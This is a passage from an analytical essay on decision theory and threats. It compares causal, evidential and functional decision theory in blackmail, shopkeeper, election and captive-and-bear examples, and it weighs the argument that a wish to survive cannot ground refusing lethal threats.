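# Whether a wish to survive can ground resistance to threats: values, commitment and timeless decision theory

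## Threats, predictors and decision theories

Decision theory studies what makes a choice rational, and threats are a hard case for it. Someone who gives in to a threat usually loses less than he would if it were carried out, but a reputation for giving in attracts more threats. So once a threat has arrived, a rational agent has to decide how much weight to give to how he tends to respond to threats.

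Since about 2009 a small group of writers, many of them outside university philosophy, have developed theories on which it is often rational to refuse to give in to threats. The first of these to become well known was timeless decision theory. Some of its adherents also argue that an agent who resists threats only because it wants to live will give in once someone threatens its life, and will face more such threats as a result. They conclude that the agent's commitment to refuse must rest on something prior to the wish to survive.

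In a threat, one agent (the threatener) tells another (the target) that she will harm him unless he does what she demands, and she says this in order to make him do it. The target complies if he does what she demands, and refuses if he declines and accepts the risk of harm. A robber at a till is a threatener, but a dangerous storm is not, because its course doesn't depend on how people would respond to it. Threateners take the target's response into account, so many of them are also predictors, meaning agents who forecast what the target would do and act on the forecast.

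An act is a single choice in a single situation, such as handing over a wallet tonight. A policy covers every situation that might arise. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) define a policy in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* as a map from observations to actions, such as "pay if a letter comes, otherwise carry on as usual".

### Expected utility and the two standard theories

The theories at issue all recommend the option with the highest expected utility. To find it, the agent lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the utility of each (how much he values it) by its probability if he performs the act, and adds up the results:

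EU(act) = P(outcome 1 if act) × U(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2 if act) × U(outcome 2) + …

If utility is proportional to money, a one-in-ten chance of losing $500 counts as a loss of $50. The theories agree on this arithmetic and on the utilities, but they disagree about how to interpret "if" in the question "What will happen if I do this?"

In causal decision theory (CDT), the "if" is causal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities must reflect what an act would bring about, not just what it is evidence for. A CDT agent imagines changing the act and its effects while holding everything else fixed. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability instead. An EDT agent asks how good the news would be if he learned that he performs each act, and picks the act that would be the best news.

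EDT and CDT give the same advice most of the time, but they disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take a closed box alone, or take both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she forecast that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if she forecast that he would take both. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because that has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of $11,000. CDT recommends taking both, because the agent's choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and the open box adds $1,000 either way. The predictor usually foresees that CDT agents will reason this way, so they usually leave with only $1,000.

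EDT also has a problem case. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, so EDT in its simple form recommends against it, even though abstaining would not prevent the cancer. The example is contrived, and defenders of EDT have replies to it, but it illustrates a mistake that CDT avoids, which is treating an act as a way to change an outcome when it is only evidence of that outcome.

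### Timeless, functional and updateless choice

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory* (TDT), proposed that an agent should regard his decision as the output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) generalised the idea in *Functional Decision Theory* (FDT). Both works came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies decision theory for its bearing on artificial agents. An FDT agent asks which output of his decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, given that the same output will occur wherever the procedure runs or someone accurately predicts it. In Newcomb's problem he takes one box, because the predictor has a working model of him that will produce the same output. In the lesion case he smokes, because the lesion contains no model of him.

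An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before he made any observations. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an algorithm that never explicitly revises its probabilities in light of what it observes. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose policy is best as estimated by its prior beliefs. In Dai's first example, a coin is tossed. On heads, a predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, she gives him $10,000, but only if she predicts that he would have paid on heads. If the predictor is accurate, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average before the toss. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $100. An updateless agent still pays, because that policy looked best before the toss.

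FDT and updateless choice overlap a good deal. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that selects policies rather than actions, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply all this to threats in a case they call the mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. When the program starts, it sends the target a letter telling him so. She cannot stop it once it is running, and only a payment of $1,000 from the target within 24 hours will. She wants the $1,000 but doesn't want to expose herself, so she runs the program only if she expects him to pay, and she predicts his choice perfectly. Should he pay when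 the letter arrives?

A CDT agent considers what his choice can still affect. The program is running, and he can't change the fact that she started it. He pays, because he would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing.

An EDT agent also pays, because he conditions on having received the letter. Given the letter, he expects to lose $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses. If he is certain that the blackmailer predicts perfectly, he must assign probability zero to receiving the letter and refusing. He still pays in that case, because EDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it ignores options with probability zero, which leaves paying as his only option.

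An FDT agent compares two outputs of his decision procedure for the input "a letter has arrived". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer predicts this and runs the program, and he loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she predicts that too and sees that running the program would expose her for no gain, so she doesn't run it and he loses nothing. The second outcome is better for him, so he refuses.

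| Theory | What the target holds fixed | Result of paying | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The program is already running | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |
| EDT | The letter has arrived | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 (or not considered) | Pay |
| FDT | The forecast matches the output of his procedure | −$1,000 | $0 | Refuse |

Updateless choice agrees with FDT here, since before any letter has come, a policy of refusing looks better than a policy of paying. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier used a case with the same structure and larger sums, and the verdicts are the same. In their case, the target is an artificial agent that trades on the stock market, the demand is $100 million and the damage is $150 million to each side. With a perfect predictor, the size of the sums doesn't affect the verdicts as long as the demand is smaller than the damage. The size begins to matter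 once the predictor can make mistakes.

Because the blackmailer is exposed to the harm herself, she has a reason to avoid targets who will refuse. Without that reason, a forecast of refusal would not protect anyone. A threatener who enjoyed the harm, or lost nothing from it, might run the program even if she expected the target to refuse.

CDT and EDT agents can see that they are vulnerable to blackmail. Before the blackmailer makes her forecast, either would pay for a device that bound them to refuse, and would come out ahead at any price under $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against both theories. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance, it should also be rational to act as though one had, which FDT agents do without needing the device.

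The obvious objection is that the target is holding the letter, so he knows that one came and has no reason to give weight to a world in which none did. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the CDT agent also relies on an impossibility. When he pictures himself refusing and losing $1,000,000, he pictures a perfect predictor wrongly forecasting that he would pay. Blackmailers leave an agent alone if he instead imagines that no letter came. This answer seems right as far as it goes, but with a perfect predictor nobody ever refuses after receiving the letter, so the case never shows a refuser losing the $1,000,000.

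The mechanical blackmail case shows that refusers keep their money, but it cannot by itself show which standard of rationality is right. The review *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) traces the disagreement to this choice of standard. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent who has it. Defenders of the standard theories can grant that one-boxers end up richer and still maintain that someone facing two boxes whose contents are already fixed does best to take both. Applied to blackmail, their position would be that it is good to be a refuser but rational to pay once the letter has arrived. Some causal decision theorists accept the resulting inconsistency over time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the blackmailer does not penalise agents for their decision theory, because she responds only to a forecast of what they will do, and any agent can escape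 blackmail by predictably refusing.

### Subjunctive dependence

FDT's verdict relies on the claim that the forecast depends in some sense on the decision, although the forecast came first. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and explain it with calculators. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe each add 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who reads 7,336 on the first can be almost certain what the second displays, because both compute the same function. Similarly, the blackmailer runs a model of the target's decision procedure, in her head, on paper or on a computer, with the input "a letter has arrived". The target later runs the procedure itself. If the model is accurate, the two answers agree without any signal travelling back in time.

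Causal dependence counts as a special case. A clerk who copies down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. A coincidental match does not count as dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. The lesion is similarly independent of the smoker's decision, since it would be there whatever the smoker decided. The blackmailer's forecast does depend on the target's decision, in the same way that two calculators' answers to the same sum are linked.

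The idea has a weakness, which its proponents acknowledge. If the target's procedure in fact outputs "refuse", it does so by logical necessity, just as the sum must come to 7,336. Asking what would follow if it had output "pay" therefore means asking what would follow from a contradiction, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason about that. There is also no established method for inferring subjunctive dependence from observation, as there is for causation. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on FDT, likewise notes that a full statement of the theory will need an account of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar enough to count.

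The gap doesn't matter in the mechanical blackmail case, because the predictor is perfect by stipulation. In real cases, the target has to judge how closely the threatener's forecast tracks the target's reasoning. A swindler who posts the same letter to ten thousand strangers hasn't modelled any of them in particular, so the way one recipient makes decisions has little or no influence on whether the letter was sent to him. That recipient needs some other reason to refuse.

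### Clock time and logical time

A barista starts making a flat white at two minutes to eight because a regular customer comes in at eight every morning and orders one. The barista takes the order as given before the customer places it, and would make tea if the customer were the sort of person who ordered tea. In *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, Abram Demski (2018) describes one decision as later than another in logical time if it takes the other as given, even if it happens first. In this sense, the customer's order comes before the coffee. Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and does not want anyone to formalise it.

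Game theorists already make a similar distinction. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out that they call two choices simultaneous when neither player knows the other's choice, since neither can then respond to the other. Two sealed bids therefore count as simultaneous even if one bidder posted hers a week early.

Suppose a blackmailer forecasts her target's response on Monday, and he answers her letter on Tuesday. A CDT agent treats her move as given and chooses his best response to it, which means she could safely take that response as given before she moved. An FDT agent treats his answer to such letters as logically prior to her forecast, which has to fit it. Being logically prior is an advantage here, as it can be in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Both sides may try to gain this advantage.

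These theories take an agent's utilities as given and differ only over how he should compare his options. The target of the mechanical blackmail refuses because he wants to keep his money and refusers keep more of it, so his refusal rests on his desire for what the blackmailer threatens to take. That seems harmless when $1,000,000 is at stake. But if the program will kill him unless he pays, and he cares most about staying alive, then his wish to live is his reason for refusing and also gives him the strongest possible reason to pay. What does an agent's refusal of threats rest on, and does that basis hold when the threat is to its life?

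## The argument that a wish to survive defeats itself

Wanting to live looks like a good reason to refuse threats, since people who give in attract more of them. The argument that this reason defeats itself has six steps:

1. An agent refuses threats because refusing helps him survive.
2. Once someone threatens his life, complying gives him a better chance of survival than refusing does.
3. He acts on his reason as it stands at that moment.
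4. So he complies.
5. Threateners foresee this and threaten his life more often.
6. So acting on his wish to survive makes him less likely to survive.

A reason like this is self-undermining because acting on it makes the end it serves less likely, so people who accept the argument look for a prior basis for the commitment to refuse. The argument grew out of blog posts and comments, and no single text seems to set it out in full, so these six steps are a reconstruction.

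### A shopkeeper and a gang

In an invented example of the argument, a gang demands money from shopkeepers at gunpoint. Each time, paying carries a 1% risk of death, because the handover can go wrong, and refusing carries a 90% risk. Every month, the gang visits the shopkeepers who pay. It mostly leaves refusers alone, because shooting them brings in no money and attracts the police. Only one refuser in twenty receives a demand in a given year.

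A shopkeeper who always pays will make 120 payments in ten years, and his chance of surviving them all is 0.99^120, or about 30%. One who always refuses has a 4.5% risk of death each year (5% × 90%), so his chance of surviving ten years is about 63%. A shopkeeper who wants to live would therefore rather be a refuser.

Suppose a gunman then comes to demand payment. If the shopkeeper pays and goes on paying, his chance of living another ten years is still about 30%. If he refuses, he has a 10% chance of surviving the afternoon and a refuser's prospects after that, so his overall chance is about 6%. If he wants to live, he now does better to pay. He can't get the advantages of both policies by resolving to refuse and then paying if a demand comes, because that makes him a payer, and if the gang can tell, it will visit him every month.

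### What the steps assume

Step 1 assumes that the agent refuses only in order to survive. A shopkeeper who also hates the gang, or doesn't want to fund its attacks on his neighbours, still has those reasons when the gun appears. They may not be strong enough to make him refuse, but the argument as stated doesn't cover him.

The claim that complying is safer once the threat has arrived (step 2) depends on how the threatener behaves afterwards. If she means to kill the target whatever he does, complying gains him nothing. Step 2 can also fail when she keeps her word but the target expects more threats. Suppose that refusing the gang is fatal half the time instead of nine times in ten, and that if a shopkeeper refuses today, the gang treats him as a refuser from then on. Refusing the man with the gun now gives him about a 39% chance of living another ten years, while paying still gives him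 30%. A CDT agent who cares only about his life should refuse, because refusing will cause the gang to visit him less. The argument therefore works only if refusing is very likely to be fatal or the target expects this threat to be the last.

Step 3 matters most. It describes an agent who waits until the threat has arrived and then compares the acts still open to him. Unlike an FDT agent, CDT and EDT agents both choose this way, which is why they pay the mechanical blackmailer. Suppose the blackmailer's program would kill her and her target instead of exposing them, and the target cares only about his own survival. If he is an FDT agent, he still refuses, as long as paying carries even a slight risk to his life. He has the same wish to live as the agent in the argument but chooses differently, so steps 4 to 6 don't apply to him.

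An agent who would otherwise decide after the threat can also bind himself in advance, as CDT and EDT agents would pay to do in the blackmail case. If the shopkeeper could take a pill that made him refuse every demand, he would take it because he wants to live. His refusal would then rest on his wish to survive, since that wish led him to take the pill before the gang arrived.

Step 5 assumes that threateners can tell who would give in, and that they gain by threatening those people. It also affects which threats they make. The agent in step 1 may well refuse a demand backed by a smaller harm, such as a threat to burn down his shop, because giving in would attract more dangerous demands later. A threatener who understands this will threaten to shoot him instead. If people know that he will do anything to stay alive, they can threaten his life to get whatever else he has, including his freedom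 and his loyalty.

Step 6 does not follow from step 5 alone. More threats raise the risk of death only if complying is also dangerous. If every payment were safe, the shopkeeper could pay each month for fifty years and lose nothing but money. The gang might raise its demands until his life was hardly worth living, but an agent who values only survival would not count that as a loss. His wish to live undermines itself only if each payment carries some risk, like the 1% in the example, or the demands eventually grow until he can't meet them.

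Step 6 also requires that refusing deters threats. In *The Zizians*, Apollo Mojave makes a related objection to the followers of a blogger called Ziz. Mojave is hostile to the group and wrote the piece to warn people away from it. In Mojave's account, they believe that surrender is never valid, because a strategy of giving in invites coercion, while fighting bitterly deters it. Mojave grants that this reasoning is often valid, but objects that the group applies it without considering who is stronger. People too weak to deter the other side by fighting may end up in jail or dead.

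This objection also applies to the shopkeeper. Suppose the gang has nothing to fear from the police and shoots refusers to frighten everyone else. It then has no reason to visit refusers less often than payers, and a refuser is unlikely to survive more than a few months. Paying is now the safer policy both before and after the gang arrives, so a shopkeeper who pays in order to live isn't undermining his own survival.

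### What Ziz argues

The closest thing to a source for the argument is Ziz's writing, which supports only part of it. In her blog essay *Narrative Breadcrumbs vs Grizzly Bear*, Ziz asks how people can learn to act on decision theory when the stakes are high. She starts with someone with a gun facing a charging grizzly bear. He fires because he wants to live and believes guns work. He doesn't need a separate desire to be the sort of person who uses guns correctly, and such a desire would be far too weak to matter at that moment. If he thought the gun couldn't fire, he would use it as a club.

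Ziz thinks refusing extortion has to work the same way. Some people refuse because they have tied their pride or identity to refusing. She compares these motives to a trail of breadcrumbs, which a person will ignore once a bear is chasing him. The motive for taking a path, she writes, "needs to flow from the motive to escape the bear". Only then will it grow in proportion to what is at stake.

Ziz's thesis is hard to reconcile with the claim that commitments must rest on something prior to survival. If an agent's life is at stake, her thesis implies that his wish to live should strengthen his refusal, while the reconstructed argument implies that this wish will make him comply. Ziz instead thinks people give in because they don't really believe that being a refuser prevents threats.

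But belief alone doesn't seem to be enough. Unlike shooting a bear that is already charging, refusing a demand that has already arrived can't prevent the threat. The shopkeeper may be certain that refusers live longer on average and still see that refusing today would cut his chances from 30% to 6%. To refuse, he also has to choose according to which policy is best, and according to step 3 he doesn't.

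Ziz addresses this difficulty in a later comment under the essay. She distinguishes between decisions that preserve a situation and decisions that would have prevented it. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem preserves the situation, because it goes with a world in which the closed box is full. A target who refuses a threat acts so that the threat would never have been made, even though he can see that it has been. Ziz calls this "collapsing the timeline", and she complains that the usual teaching of TDT ignores how it feels to do this when all the evidence suggests that it has failed. She also mocks the idea that a blackmailer will give up as soon as a target mentions subjunctive dependence. A real blackmailer might escalate until the target gives in.

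In the same comment, Ziz regrets one of the essay's examples, in which a captive has to stand still in front of an emperor's bear, because what TDT recommends there looks like submission. She now thinks of vengeance as the natural prototype of TDT. A vengeful target wants the threatener to fail, even when she has a gun to his head. Another reply, apparently also by Ziz, adds that she cares about justice even if everyone is going to die. These remarks come much closer to the idea of values prior to survival, but they are brief asides, and neither contains the six steps.

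Mojave says Ziz also believes that about 95% of people can use their full abilities only to survive or to protect their offspring, an idea that may have contributed to the argument. If it were true, most people could refuse threats wholeheartedly only for the sake of their own lives or their children's. But Mojave doesn't connect this theory with the argument about threats and offers no evidence for it.

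Ziz also objects to one obvious remedy, binding one's later self. In an earlier post, which *Self-Blackmail and Alternatives* quotes at length, she argues that the self who makes a commitment can't foresee everything that will matter to the self who has to keep it.

### The election example

The main worked example in *Narrative Breadcrumbs vs Grizzly Bear* is about preventing a nuclear war. A voter believes that one of two presidential candidates is much more likely to start one, and that nothing else about the election matters as much. The safer candidate knows that this voter will cast the deciding vote, and people she hired to study him have concluded that he would never vote for the riskier candidate. So she helps the riskier candidate win the other party's primary, which leaves the voter with no acceptable choice except her.

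The manoeuvre works, and the voter must decide how to vote in the general election. If he votes for the riskier candidate, that candidate will certainly win. If he votes for the better one, the riskier candidate still has a 25% chance of winning. The chance of nuclear war is 10% if the riskier candidate wins and 1% if anyone else does.

The better candidate has created a danger without announcing a threat, because she expects the voter to respond in a way that benefits her. Voting for her therefore amounts to complying, and voting for her rival amounts to refusing. Ziz told an acquaintance that she would vote for the riskier candidate in this case, because the manoeuvre was a form of blackmail. The acquaintance asked how she could care more about not being blackmailed than about averting nuclear war. Ziz concedes in the essay that pride in one's rationality would be a poor reason for the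 vote. She thinks it makes sense only for someone who really believes that being a person who refuses would have kept the riskier candidate from winning the primary.

Ziz gives the risk of war after a vote for the better candidate as 2.5%, which leaves out the 1% risk if that candidate wins. The correct figure is:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 1% = 3.25%

On election night, then, complying means a 3.25% risk of war and refusing means a 10% risk. If the better candidate had never attempted the manoeuvre, the risk would have been 1%.

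The comparison changes if the voter chooses a policy before the primary. Suppose that a policy of complying always invites the manoeuvre, so that it leads to a 3.25% risk. Let *d* be the probability that a policy of refusing deters it. The risk of war under that policy is:

*d* × 1% + (1 − *d*) × 10%

The two policies are equally risky when *d* is 75%, and refusing is safer when *d* is higher. Ziz's mistaken figure of 2.5% raises that threshold to 83%, which makes refusal look harder to justify than it is.

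Candidates might not try the manoeuvre on every voter who would comply. Each attempt raises the risk of war by 2.25 percentage points if the voter complies and by 9 points, four times as much, if he refuses. Refusing is therefore the better policy if refusers face the manoeuvre less than a quarter as often as compliers do. If candidates try it on 40% of compliers, for example, refusing is better only if they try it on fewer than 10% of refusers.

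A candidate who expects a voter to refuse has a strong reason to leave him alone, because the manoeuvre would hand the election to her rival. The main danger for the voter is that she wrongly expects him to comply. He also has to know that she was responsible, because if the riskier candidate won the primary without her help, refusing would raise the risk of war from 3.25% to 10% and deter nobody. Ziz based the scenario on a headline she hadn't checked, and a real voter would often know only what such a headline said.

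The voter's position has the same structure as the shopkeeper's. He wants to be a refuser because refusers make war less likely. Once the riskier candidate has won the primary, complying makes war less likely. If he acts on that, candidates who foresee it will use the manoeuvre against him, and the risk of war will be higher than if he had been a refuser. His own survival plays no part in this reasoning, which would be the same if he expected to die of an illness the following week. The same problem can arise for any end that a threatener can endanger, such as the safety of the agent's children.

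Threats to an agent's own life differ from other threats in that a target killed for refusing can't benefit from his reputation as a refuser, whereas one who loses $1,000,000 can. A reputation earned by dying is therefore worth nothing to a target who cares only about his own survival. If he also cares about other people, his death might still achieve something he wants, such as making the gang less willing to threaten his neighbours.

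### Two meanings of "prior"

In the claim that commitments must rest on something prior to survival, "prior" can refer to the order of reasons or the order of choice. An end is prior to survival in the order of reasons if the agent wants to survive for the sake of that end, as a mother might want to live so that she can raise her children. A policy is prior to a threat in the order of choice if the agent settles on it before the threat arrives. It is also prior, in logical time, if the threatener takes it as given when she decides whether to make the threat.

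An agent can have either kind of priority without the other:

| What the agent ultimately wants | If he chooses after the threat | If he chooses a policy before the threat |
|---|---|---|
| His own survival | Complies, like the shopkeeper facing the gun | Refuses if refusal deters well enough |
| Something else that the threat endangers | Complies, like the voter on election night | Refuses if refusal deters well enough |
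| Something that complying would destroy | Refuses | Refuses |

The last row covers someone like a resistance fighter who wants to live only to protect her comrades. If her captors tell her to betray them all or die, complying would destroy what she wants to live for, so she refuses whether or not she planned for this. Her values are enough here, but only because this demand conflicts with them. If her captors instead threatened to kill her comrades unless she handed over money, she would be in the same position as the voter.

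People who say that a commitment must rest on something prior to survival usually seem to mean prior in the order of reasons. The six steps don't support the claim on that reading. The voter has an end that is prior to his own survival but still complies. An agent who values only his own survival can still refuse if he chooses by policy. So an end beyond survival is neither sufficient nor necessary for refusing a lethal threat.

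The order of choice fits the argument much better, because step 3 is about when the agent chooses. The shopkeeper complies because he waits until the man with the gun is in front of him and then looks for the safest act. If he had chosen a policy beforehand, his wish to live would have led him to choose refusal. That policy protects him only if he still follows it when the man walks in.

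## Choosing before or after the threat

Resolving to refuse is much easier than refusing at gunpoint. *Narrative Breadcrumbs vs Grizzly Bear* ends with a test of whether someone can keep such a resolution. An emperor who enjoys watching his pet bear chase and kill people has brought a captive to a forest below his tower. She can't outrun the bear, but she thinks she has a 25% chance of tiring it out by dodging around trees. Captives who don't run spoil the bear's training, so the emperor would rather not feed them to it. So she shouts that if he lets the bear out, she will stand still and bare her throat.

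The emperor can read people's faces with 99% accuracy. He studies her through a spyglass, tells her that she won't do it and that he would have let her go if she had meant it, and opens the cage. The bear charges. Should she run or stand still?

The emperor demands nothing, so this isn't strictly a threat, but like a threatener he acts on a forecast of how she would respond. Running gives him the chase he wants, so it corresponds to complying, and standing still corresponds to refusing.

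### Survival by policy and by act

Take 99% accuracy to mean that the emperor correctly reads 99% of the captives who would stand and 99% of those who would run. A captive whose policy is to stand dies only if he misreads her, so she has a 99% chance of survival. A captive whose policy is to run survives if he misreads her and frees her, or if he lets the bear out and she escapes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 25.75%

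Standing is the better policy even if the emperor is much less perceptive. If his accuracy is *p*, a stander survives with probability *p* and a runner with probability (1 − *p*) + 0.25*p*. Standing is better when

*p* > 1/(2 − 0.25)

which is about 57%, not much better than tossing a coin. A higher chance of escape raises that threshold, but at 99% accuracy standing remains the better policy until runners escape almost 99% of the time.

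Once the bear is out, the captive has a 25% chance of surviving if she runs and none if she stands. The emperor's accuracy no longer matters, because he has already made his forecast.

The formal definitions given by Yudkowsky and Soares show how the theories arrive at different comparisons. Let V be the value of the outcome, E its expected value, and x what the agent has observed. The two theories choose the *a* that maximises these quantities:

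CDT: E(V | do(act = *a*), observation = x)

FDT: E(V | do(output of my procedure for input x = *a*))

The "do" marks what the agent imagines changing. In the CDT formula, the bear is loose in every scenario the captive compares, so she compares 25% with 0%. In the FDT formula, the observation that the bear is loose only identifies which output she is choosing, which is her response to a loose bear. Whether the bear gets loose depends on that response, so she compares 99% with 25.75%.

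Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents who choose a policy in advance do better whenever that method and waiting to choose lead to different actions. A policy can include any response that a person who waits would make, as well as some that she wouldn't. This is right if we measure success before the observation, but the captive with a bear running at her may ask why she should still use that measure.

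Ziz's essay offers an answer based on trust. She imagines people who accept the solution to the Monty Hall problem without finding it intuitive. A contestant picks one of three doors, a host opens a losing door from the other two, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. Ziz expects that such people would switch without any struggle if a bear were chasing them, because they trust the reasoning. That seems plausible, but switching doors improves their chances given everything they know at that moment. Standing still reduces the captive's chances from 25% to nothing, so a captive who trusts the arithmetic completely could still run.

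### Three captives

Captives with different values fare differently in this case:

| What the captive values | If she chooses once the bear is loose | If she chooses a policy beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own survival | Runs (25% against 0%) | Stands (99% against 25.75%) |
| Her survival, as a means of raising her children | Runs | Stands |
| Refusal itself, more than a one-in-four chance of life | Stands | Stands |

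The first two captives both run if they choose after the threat and stand if they choose before it. The mother's deeper purpose doesn't change her choice, because she can't raise her children if the bear kills her.

The third captive stands whether she chooses before or after the threat, and the emperor will usually see this and free her. So she is nearly four times as likely to survive as a captive who cares only about survival and waits to see what happens. But she has to value refusing strongly, more than the chance of life she gives up by not running. If runners escaped 90% of the time, she would have to value refusing more than a 90% chance of life.

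So a captive stands either because she has chosen by policy or because she values refusal directly.

### The case for running

The captive adopted her policy of standing still in order to stay alive, but the bear is now coming towards her, and following the policy will kill her. Standing still can't undo the bear's release. The standers whom the emperor freed are other people, or versions of her who never existed, so their freedom doesn't help her.

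A lethal version of the mechanical blackmail illustrates the same point. The blackmailer starts a curse that will kill both her and her target unless he pays her $1,000. Once her letter has arrived, he can either pay and live, or refuse and die without ever enjoying the peace that refusers are supposed to get.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, presses this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a man who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts his response extremely reliably, though not infallibly. The man is certain he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone in future. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay. Under FDT, he should refuse, because refusers seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for a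 man who has already been threatened.

He also points out that FDT, oddly, evaluates refusal by looking at situations in which nobody refuses. For example, the 99% figure for standing still comes entirely from captives who walk free and never have to face a bear, while all the captives who do stand still in front of one die. Schwarz would accept 99% as an assessment of a disposition, but not as an answer to what will happen if a captive facing the bear stands still now.

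*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives the most extreme case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and taking that box will burn him slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated him to predict his choice. She put the bomb in the left box if she predicted that he would take the right one, and otherwise left it empty. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she predicted he would take the right box. He is the last person in the universe, so he has no reputation to protect and nobody will predict his behaviour again.

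FDT tells him to take the left box. If his procedure outputs "left", the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb in the box, which saves him $100. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent is certain what situation he is in and what each option will bring, he should choose the option with the highest utility. The agent can see the bomb, so he is certain of both.

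Bomb is a powerful case against FDT, but it is less relevant to the wish to survive than it looks. FDT recommends the left box only to someone who would accept a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death to save $100. Most people would, since they run far greater risks whenever they cross a road. But an agent who cared only about surviving would not. Taking the right box carries no risk of death, so he would choose it both before and after seeing the bomb. The captive's position is worse, because the policy that gives her the best chance of living also requires her to die.

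*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, adds a case in which the agent has already received the benefit. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates a sleeper to find out whether, thirty years after waking, he would painfully cut off his own leg for no benefit. She wakes him only if she predicts that he would. Thirty years later, under FDT he should do it, because people with that disposition are the ones who wake up. Bentham's Bulldog objects that the probability that he is awake is already 100%, and cutting off his leg can't raise it.

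The leg case differs from the bear case in how many people have to carry out the policy. Almost everyone with the leg-cutting policy wakes up and has to lose a leg, so the loss is a normal part of the policy. Only one in a hundred captives with the standing policy ever has to stand. The leg case shows how strange it can be to give up a leg for something one already has, while the captive has to die for a benefit she has visibly failed to get.

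These critics can all grant that being disposed to refuse threats is useful. They object only to the act of refusing, as in an older dispute about dispositions and acts.

### Whether the release depends on the captive

Defenders of FDT reply that the critics have misunderstood why the bear is loose. The emperor released it because he foresaw that the captive would run, so its release isn't simply bad luck. If she were going to stand, he would almost certainly have let her go. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT along these lines, by appeal to subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Someone who sees two full boxes may be tempted to take both, but people who would do so find an empty box 99 times out of 100.

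This reply shows that standing is the better policy, provided that the forecast really does depend on what she would do. Being right 99% of the time doesn't guarantee that. Suppose that 99% of all captives would run, and the emperor lets the bear out every time. He is right 99% of the time, but he never frees anyone, so a policy of standing means certain death and a policy of running gives a 25% chance of survival. The better policy depends on how often he frees runners and how often he frees standers. If he never frees a runner by mistake, standing is better as long as he frees more than a quarter of the standers.

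The captive's best choice also depends on what the emperor sees in her face. MacAskill objects that a predictor needn't run anything like the agent's algorithm. The predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading, FDT treats that as a mere correlation and gives the same advice as CDT. Similarly, the emperor might be looking for a timid temperament, which most runners have. A timid captive who resolved to stand would still look timid, and he would still let the bear out, so she would do better to run. Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, suggests that such correlations may partly reflect shared reasoning. In that case the emperor's prediction would still depend to some degree on how the captive reasons, and she would need to know how much.

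Suppose the emperor does detect what she would do. Demski defends FDT mainly by arguing that a policy should maximise expected utility according to the probabilities that define the problem, including the chance of never facing the bad situation. By that standard, taking the left box in Bomb is an excellent bet. Someone who finds a bomb there is like a gambler who had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, lost, and complains that the bet now looks irrational.

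MacAskill objects to judging choices by earlier probabilities. He imagines someone who used to believe he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found he prefers hummus. It would be silly for him to order avocado because it looked better beforehand. Demski answers that the best policy, even judged beforehand, was to order whichever sandwich one turned out to prefer. Someone who chooses by policy can therefore still use what he learns. A policy of standing also responds to information, since it specifies what to do if the bear gets out.

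Demski's answer deals with the sandwiches, but the comparison between the captive and the gambler is weaker. The gambler has no decision left to make once the dice have landed, whereas the captive can still run. She is more like someone who has bet on credit, lost, and sees that she can leave without paying. Demski could reply that no bookmaker who foresaw her leaving would have taken the bet. That is true, but this bookmaker has already taken it, and she can still leave.

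Both sides are therefore right about the numbers but disagree about when to do the calculation. Schwarz concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdict from neutral premises. But even if the critics are right about rationality, the defenders are still right that a captive who would accept the critics' argument when she saw the bear is a runner, and that a perceptive emperor will treat her as one.

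### What a perfect predictor rules out

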